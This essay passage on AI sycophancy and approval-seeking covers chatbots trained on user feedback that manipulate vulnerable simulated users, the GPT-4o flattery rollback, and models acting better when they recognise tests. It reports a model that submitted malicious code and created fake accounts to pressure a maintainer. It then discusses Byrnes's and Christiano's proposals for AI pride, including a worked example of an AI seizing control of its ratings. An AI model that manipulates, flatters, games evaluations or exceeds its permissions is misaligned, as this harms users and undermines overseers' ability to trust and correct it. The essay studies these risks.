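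The filter removed much of the harmful material from the therapy and politics conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that were left.

The researchers also gave one of the trained therapy chatbots a private scratchpad to reason in before it answered. This reasoning almost never led it to reject the harmful advice. It nearly always wrote that the advice was good for the user, even if that meant misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues compare this with motivated reasoning in humans, who are good at justifying what they already want to do. They do not treat the scratchpad as proof that the chatbot intended to manipulate users, because what a model writes there may not be how it reaches its answer.

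The results don't seem to be specific to one model, since several of Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The main weakness is that every user was simulated. The researchers chose the 2% figure, and only real data could show how often people reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could learn from such people even if they were rare.

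### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their experiments. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a complaint on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user accused it of calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. OpenAI's own first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

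The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem. The new reward signals weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the model more sycophantic. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the clicks. The episode is therefore good evidence that a mixture of training signals can make a model sycophantic, but it doesn't establish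 how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. The automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of information as the training. If people click thumbs up when they are flattered, a chatbot that has learned to flatter will do well in a trial that counts thumbs up. OpenAI was measuring approval when it needed to check what had produced it. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model's behaviour rather than how much they enjoyed it.

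OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even if users liked the model. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The update lasted only a few days, partly because the flattery was obvious. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, who could complain in public and compare its answers. They might not have noticed a version that treated most people well and manipulated only the most vulnerable 2%, though that would have been 10 million people.

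### How much sycophancy remains

Researchers had documented sycophancy in language models by 2022, but developers still haven't eliminated it. Cheng and colleagues showed in 2026 that people prefer AI models that take their side. They also compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. If the advisers approved of 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would approve of about 60. Developers have since replaced many of those models.

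Newer models are harder to measure because they increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, audits them by putting them in a wide range of invented situations. It also examines their internal activity for signs that they are treating a situation as a test and acting partly for that reason. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found clear signs of this in 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

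These audits cover many kinds of behaviour, so the figures don't measure sycophancy specifically, but they do mean that a low sycophancy score from such an audit could partly reflect the model behaving better when it detects a test. As cheema points out, Anthropic reports how often models recognise a test but says little about how much this changes their behaviour. Williams and colleagues' chatbots passed the public tests because the tests didn't include the kind of user the chatbots had learned to exploit, which is another reason a good sycophancy score is weak evidence.

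### Fake supporters

An AI system can also manufacture approval unrelated to its own ratings. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

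The fake accounts resemble the singer's ten thousand fake followers, but the model wasn't trying to be admired. AISI concludes that it was trying to complete its assigned task, for which it needed the maintainer's approval. A system may therefore fake support as a means to another goal, even if being liked is not one of its goals.

The incident also gives some support to what Williams and colleagues saw in their chatbot's scratchpad. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real people. They suggest that this was motivated reasoning too. Mythos 5 is far more capable than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so greater ability doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

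### Misleading people and remaking them

The evidence that training can teach a model to mislead its judges is strong, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators were real people trying to get the answers right. The evidence for flattery is also strong, since OpenAI accidentally released a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people. Models have so far selectively targeted vulnerable users only in simulations. All three are examples of what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting the people whose judgement determines the score.

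Nobody has shown an AI system altering people so that they will admire it. The chatbot that steered simulated users towards smoking came closest, but it changed only a single decision and gained a better rating, not admiration. The affirming model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did influence real people, but the researchers had told it to take the participants' side, so it hadn't learned to do this to win them over.

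This is only weak reassurance, because developers have mostly rewarded chatbots for one answer or one conversation at a time. Changing how someone feels about a chatbot might take months, and a system gets no reward for that if it is scored within minutes. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the chatbots noticeably more harmful than shorter training had.

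OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would make a chatbot less likely to flatter people in ways they later regret. It could also reward a chatbot for making users more attached to it, if attached users say they are more satisfied. A developer could check for this by asking users' friends and families, who wouldn't have spent months talking to the chatbot, whether it had been good for the users.

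## Whether pride in deserving approval survives great power

Asking friends and families would stop working once the chatbot could win them over too, and a powerful enough system might be able to win over everyone. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make an AI dislike manipulating people. Humans have something like this dislike. Adam Smith thought they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and an AI or a ruler with that desire would have little use for praise obtained by fraud.

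### Judging a plan by what people want now

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one approach in the 2010s. His *Approval directed agents* describes an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the AI that runs the town's buses were approval-directed, and it considered persuading residents that a forty-minute wait is normal. It would judge the plan by what residents think of it today, before it has changed their minds, and they would hate it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares this with making an agent judge plans by its present reward function, except that here the system uses the residents' present opinions instead.

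Christiano also expects an approval-directed agent's mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, and somebody will probably notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake, because people would change the goal if they found out.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them. If it plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when it can see better ones. Christiano suggests that Arthur could estimate how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants. Hugh could also rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move.

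Hugh can't inspect every plan himself, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so an AI doing many years' worth of work would need billions or trillions of ratings. Arthur would have to rely on a learned imitation of Hugh, which may diverge from the real man and can't judge plans that he wouldn't understand. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh doesn't know what those are, so even an accurate imitation of him wouldn't help the AI decide.

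### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building such an agent would work very well, but he argues that human pride already works in much the same way. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who thinks honesty is important. A few words of praise from Hugh could change Alex's life, but Alex doesn't want to trick Hugh into thinking he's honest, even if he's sure the trick would work.

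Alex cares about how Hugh would react to the plan now, as well as what Hugh will think of him later. The trick would leave Hugh impressed, but Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan now. Approval Reward responds to thoughts, so the plan feels bad as soon as Alex thinks of it, and he looks for another one. This happens even if the real Hugh would never find out, and Hugh doesn't have to exist, since people also take pride in acting as Jesus or a cartoon character would want them to.

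Byrnes doesn't claim that pride always wins. Alex might trick Hugh anyway if he had a strong enough reason.

Rewarding an AI for good behaviour probably wouldn't be enough to give it this kind of pride. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following the rules, which wouldn't make it follow them when nobody is looking. Alex's brain, by contrast, rewards or punishes him for thoughts that nobody else can see. Giving an AI Alex's pride would require a reward function that also responds to what the AI is thinking and planning.

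### Putting a price on the thought

The earlier example of deception shows what pride could add. Honest work earned an AI 6 units of approval, while deception earned an average of *9 − 29p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. Now suppose that merely having a deceptive plan in mind costs the AI 4 units. Deception then earns on average:

*9 − 29p − 4 = 5 − 29p*

| Chance of exposure | Deception without pride | Deception with pride | Honest work |
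|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 0% | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Honest work is now better even when exposure is impossible. More power can reduce *p* to zero, but it can't make deception pay.

This works only if the AI keeps losing the 4 units until it drops the plan. If it lost them just once, when it first had the idea, it would lose nothing more by going ahead, and would again be choosing between 9 and 6.

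The penalty also has to be large enough to offset the temptation. In the same example, the AI could try to take permanent control of its ratings, which would earn it 1,010 units over 101 tasks, compared with 606 for honest work. A single penalty of 4 would barely raise the chance of success the AI needs for the attempt to be worthwhile, from 60.8% to 61.2%. But if it lost 4 units during each of the 101 tasks, because it kept remembering what it had done, the total penalty would be 404, and even certain success would be worth no more than honest work.

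So pride can protect against a seizure of power only if the AI feels more ashamed of larger wrongs or stays ashamed afterwards. An AI with that much power might also be able to delete its pride. Whether its current pride would stop it depends on whether it would be ashamed of the idea.

### When the imagined judge is wrong

Alex acts on his own idea of Hugh, who may care much less about honesty than Alex thinks. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, made a related objection in the comments on Byrnes's essay. He wrote that if imagined approval departs from what is good, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". An imaginary audience can't tell Alex that he has misunderstood what honesty requires, as a real one could, because it has no knowledge beyond his own.

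Wei Dai also doubted that imagined approval motivates much important work. He could think of nobody in philosophy or long-term strategy who works mainly for the approval of a fictional or historical character, and he thinks people in those fields mostly want to impress living colleagues. Byrnes replied that he wants to learn from this motive, not copy it directly into an AI, as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building an aeroplane that looked like one. He argued that if a few people sometimes act on their self-image, even when they are confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it, then brains can do this, and he can try to find out how.

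This reply doesn't fully address Wei Dai's other worry, that some people may do good partly because their abilities are limited. A designer could limit an AI's intelligence to keep it safe, but someone else would copy the design and remove the limit.

People can also replace the judge they imagine. A king who is ashamed to face his starving subjects can imagine the approval of future historians instead. One reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* reported doing this deliberately, by substituting a fictional character. The reader, who had previously been "pathologically selfless", began to feel proud of acting selfishly and was hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is one anonymous person's account, but the weakness it describes could matter more for an AI that can edit its own mind.

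### The pessimist and the optimist

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether this kind of pride would survive extreme power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he sets out the arguments as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says he pictures this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible, so nothing would hold back a superintelligence whose lies nobody could discover. On this view, Approval Reward makes people of similar power cooperate, but it wouldn't make a superintelligence treat humans well.

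The optimist answers that a man who tries to live up to a cartoon character isn't afraid of being caught by the character and has no reason to brainwash it, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon, but a ruler who has court historians compare him with the great kings of the past does something similar.

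The pessimist then concedes that pride can work without an audience for a while, but thinks it needs occasional contact with real approval and real shame, because people tend to behave erratically or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers as a counterexample Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble".

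Lee's example only weakly supports the optimist, who admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Lee had to win elections and attract foreign investors, so he received some of the feedback that the pessimist thinks is necessary. Guriev and Treisman also regard him as a pioneer of informational autocracy, so he is not a clear example of a leader who left his public image alone.

The optimist has a better argument, based on when Byrnes feels ashamed. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But if he is confident he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, although he knows they will be annoyed and think less of him. Someone mainly protecting his reputation would worry more about the disagreement. Byrnes concludes that he is chiefly afraid of failing to be honest and correct, even in private.

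A reader suggested the pessimist could reply that someone who is sure he is right may also expect other people to eventually agree with him, so an unpopular stand could still be a bid for their approval. This is hard to rule out by introspection. Byrnes also says he is more neurotic than most people, so his experience may not be typical.

He tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind survive extreme differences in power, but that "it's not automatic" and depends on how they are set up. He has also expressed strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AGI.

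The debate then turns to a slower danger. Suppose an AI wants everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible, but is too proud to break society's rules. It might change those rules little by little until they allowed it to drug everybody. The pessimist thinks this could happen without any conscious plan, as human customs drift without anyone directing them. The optimist replies that a proud AI could look ahead, notice that it was gradually shifting people's standards, see this as wrong and stop. Byrnes now thinks the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle. But a designer would still have to find the right balance between the AI's pride and its desire for particular results, and nobody knows what that balance is.

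### Two ways to become proud

Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on how pride develops, so he distinguishes two ways this can happen. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

Bob might take what Byrnes calls the "person-first" route. His friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. When Bob talks about wine, his friends are pleased with him, and he enjoys that. Later he enjoys imagining their approval when he is alone, and he comes to see himself as a connoisseur.

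On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves drinking wine. When he meets someone who talks about it enthusiastically, he finds the conversation exciting and comes to admire that person. He then feels proud of being a connoisseur because someone he admires would approve of it. His pride still involves imagined approval, but his own tastes helped determine whose approval he imagines.

The person-first route would let programmers choose whose approval an AI cares about, but they would have little control over how the AI got that approval. Suppose they choose Hugh. On Monday he praises the AI for admitting a mistake, on Tuesday for a funny remark, and on Wednesday for a report that hides a problem he didn't notice. Because Hugh's approval is common to all three days and honesty isn't, Byrnes expects the AI to learn to come across in ways Hugh approves of, and to end up with an ordinary drive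 for status that would let it "lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval".

Programmers could try to let the AI earn approval honestly at first and then fix its motives before it discovered deception. Byrnes doubts they would get the chance, because he expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first route. He thinks that if an AI innately disliked confusion and delighted in understanding things, it could come to take pride in being honest and clear with other people. He explains his own scruples about honesty the same way. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would keep telling people they were wrong even if this annoyed them.

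This would be useful if it worked, but wanting to understand something is different from wanting to tell the truth about it. A spy, for example, wants to understand things but also deceives people. Byrnes needs some process that turns the private pleasure of understanding into the social virtue of honesty. He thinks it may involve "cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, but says he is still quite uncertain about this step. He also admits that the scheme looks "crazy and convoluted", and that he may like it partly because the AI would resemble him.

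Byrnes would keep some desire for real people's approval even in this AI. The AI has to share what it learns with people, and wanting their approval could make it respect their wishes more, although it could also encourage flattery. He thinks designers would have to balance these motives.

### Whether to keep correcting the judge

Any AI with a learned judge raises the question of whether the judge should keep learning. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" because he thinks of the judge as a set of gut reactions that mark plans as good or bad. Programmers train these reactions on examples that people have labelled, such as honest and dishonest statements.

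Suppose an AI has learned to feel ashamed of sending Hugh false messages. It later finds that it can change his opinions by choosing which true articles he sees first. If its gut reactions stopped updating before this, the AI may not sense that the new trick is dishonest, because none of the labelled examples resembled it. If they continue to update, the new labels come from Hugh, who has been reading the articles the AI selected. He may say he is very happy with its conduct, and the AI will then learn to be proud of it.

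This is why Wei Dai's objection is hard to answer. An imagined Hugh protects against manipulation because the AI can't change his mind by influencing the real Hugh. But if the real Hugh can correct the imagined one, the AI can influence the correction.

As a partial remedy, Christiano had suggested that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in important cases, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then also consult him when it was confident but mistaken. This helps with honest errors, but it works against manipulation only if Hugh's judgement is still sound when Arthur asks.

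Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continued updating. He points out that humans' values already keep changing as they get new experiences and reactions from others. He would also rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it cares about. If it wants to remain honest, it can avoid situations that would corrupt its idea of honesty, much as a recovering gambler stays away from casinos. But this helps only if the AI's values were good to begin with.

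Byrnes also hopes to postpone some of the problem by having the AI advise people instead of acting in the world, so it wouldn't immediately face the strange situations that new technology could create. But he thinks philosophical reasoning alone could change an AI's understanding enough to disrupt its old reactions.

### What people do when nobody can judge them

Economists have tested how people behave when others can't find out what they did. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave students $10 each and asked how much they would share with an anonymous student in the same room. The recipients would learn about the game but could not punish a selfish choice.

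After the students had decided, but before the recipients heard anything, the researchers offered to let the students take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Someone who cared only about money should have refused, because keeping the whole $10 was better, and so should someone who cared about the recipient, because she could keep $9 and give away the last dollar. But 20 of the 61 students took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had decided to share.

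Suppose a student thinks the recipient expects $5, and every dollar she falls short causes her 50 cents' worth of discomfort. Keeping all $10 is then worth $7.50 to her, and giving $5 leaves her with $5. Leaving quietly is worth $9, because the recipient never learns about the money and so expects none.

To test whether the students had wanted to escape the decision itself, Dana and colleagues ran another version in which the recipients would never know about the game. Recipients got any gift as an unexplained addition to their payment for other tasks. Only one of 24 students paid to leave this version.

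| | Recipient would know | Recipient would never know |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to share something | 43 of 61 (70%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Took $9 to leave quietly | 20 of 61 (33%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The students who left quietly still knew what they had done. If they were proud of being generous, their pride didn't stop them from leaving. But more than half of the students in the secret game shared something, although the recipient could never think well or badly of them for it. They may have shared out of pride or out of sympathy for the recipient, and the experiment can't separate the two.

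The researchers could still see what each student chose. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) tried to hide people's choices from the researchers as well, in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a working paper for an article they published in 1994. In each session, 14 people took an envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve envelopes contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two contained only blank slips. Each person kept ten pieces of paper and left ten for a stranger in another room. All the returned envelopes felt the same, and a stranger who found no money couldn't tell whether anyone had been selfish.

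Of the 36 people who had money to share, two thirds left nothing. Only four left $3 or more; two of them split the money equally and one gave away $9. In ordinary versions of the game, about 20% of people gave at least $4. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity mostly reflects concern about what others think, and described it as a kind of trade in which people exchange money for esteem.

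That conclusion is probably too strong. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, changed only whether the experimenter could tell who made each choice, and found no significant effect in any of three common games. The cardboard box and blank slips may have affected people in other ways, perhaps by suggesting that the researchers expected them to keep the money. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that people still shared in about 40% of cases in a later anonymous game by Hoffman's team.

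It seems to matter more whether the person affected knows. The mayor who keeps his cousin's bus contract out of the newspaper is in much the same position as someone who took the $9 and left quietly, because the people affected don't find out. Dana and colleagues compare their results with the story in Plato's *Republic* of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring of invisibility, murders the king and takes his kingdom. They argue that invisibility corrupts people more than invincibility would, because an invincible man can't be punished but still knows that people despise him. If they are right, a dictator who rules by force and hears his subjects cursing him has a restraint that a successful propagandist lacks.

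### What power adds

In those experiments, every student who divided the money had the same power over one other person. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied the amount of power. They made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers were paid. Leaders could choose options that benefited the group, or antisocial ones that earned them more but reduced the group's total.

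In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to impose their decisions. The second study followed 240 participants over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and started with high testosterone.

In the most relevant result, Bendahan and colleagues found that more honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power". This supports the pessimist, because a person's good character when she takes office may be real and still not predict much about how she will behave later. But an honest disposition isn't necessarily the pride that Byrnes describes. Someone may be honest out of habit, or because she has rarely stood to gain much by lying.

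### From ten dollars to a government or an AI

These games may make pride look weaker than it is. Few people base their self-image on what they do with an unexpected $10, and some of the students told Dana and colleagues that keeping it all was the right thing to do. Alex is proud of his honesty towards a man he deeply admires, but he could refuse to share the money with a stranger without feeling he had betrayed anything.

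On the other hand, the students faced only small temptations. A ruler who admits to a disastrous war may lose his position, his fortune and perhaps his life. He also has years to get used to each small dishonesty, and advisers who will tell him that it was necessary. The students were also not representative of future rulers. People who fight their way to the top of a dictatorship may have had less of this kind of pride to begin with.

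The results are even weaker evidence about AI. The students all had human brains and had spent their lives among people who could praise and shame them, whereas an AI might have nothing like Approval Reward unless someone built it in. If designers could build it in, the average student would matter less, because they could try to give an AI the motives of the students who shared their money inside the cardboard box instead of those of the two thirds who kept it all.

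Designers would still have to find out whether they had succeeded. Sharing a few dollars in secret is good evidence that someone will give up a few dollars, but not that she would turn down the chance to rule a country. They can offer an AI small temptations and watch what it does, but they can't safely offer it a real opportunity to take over the world.
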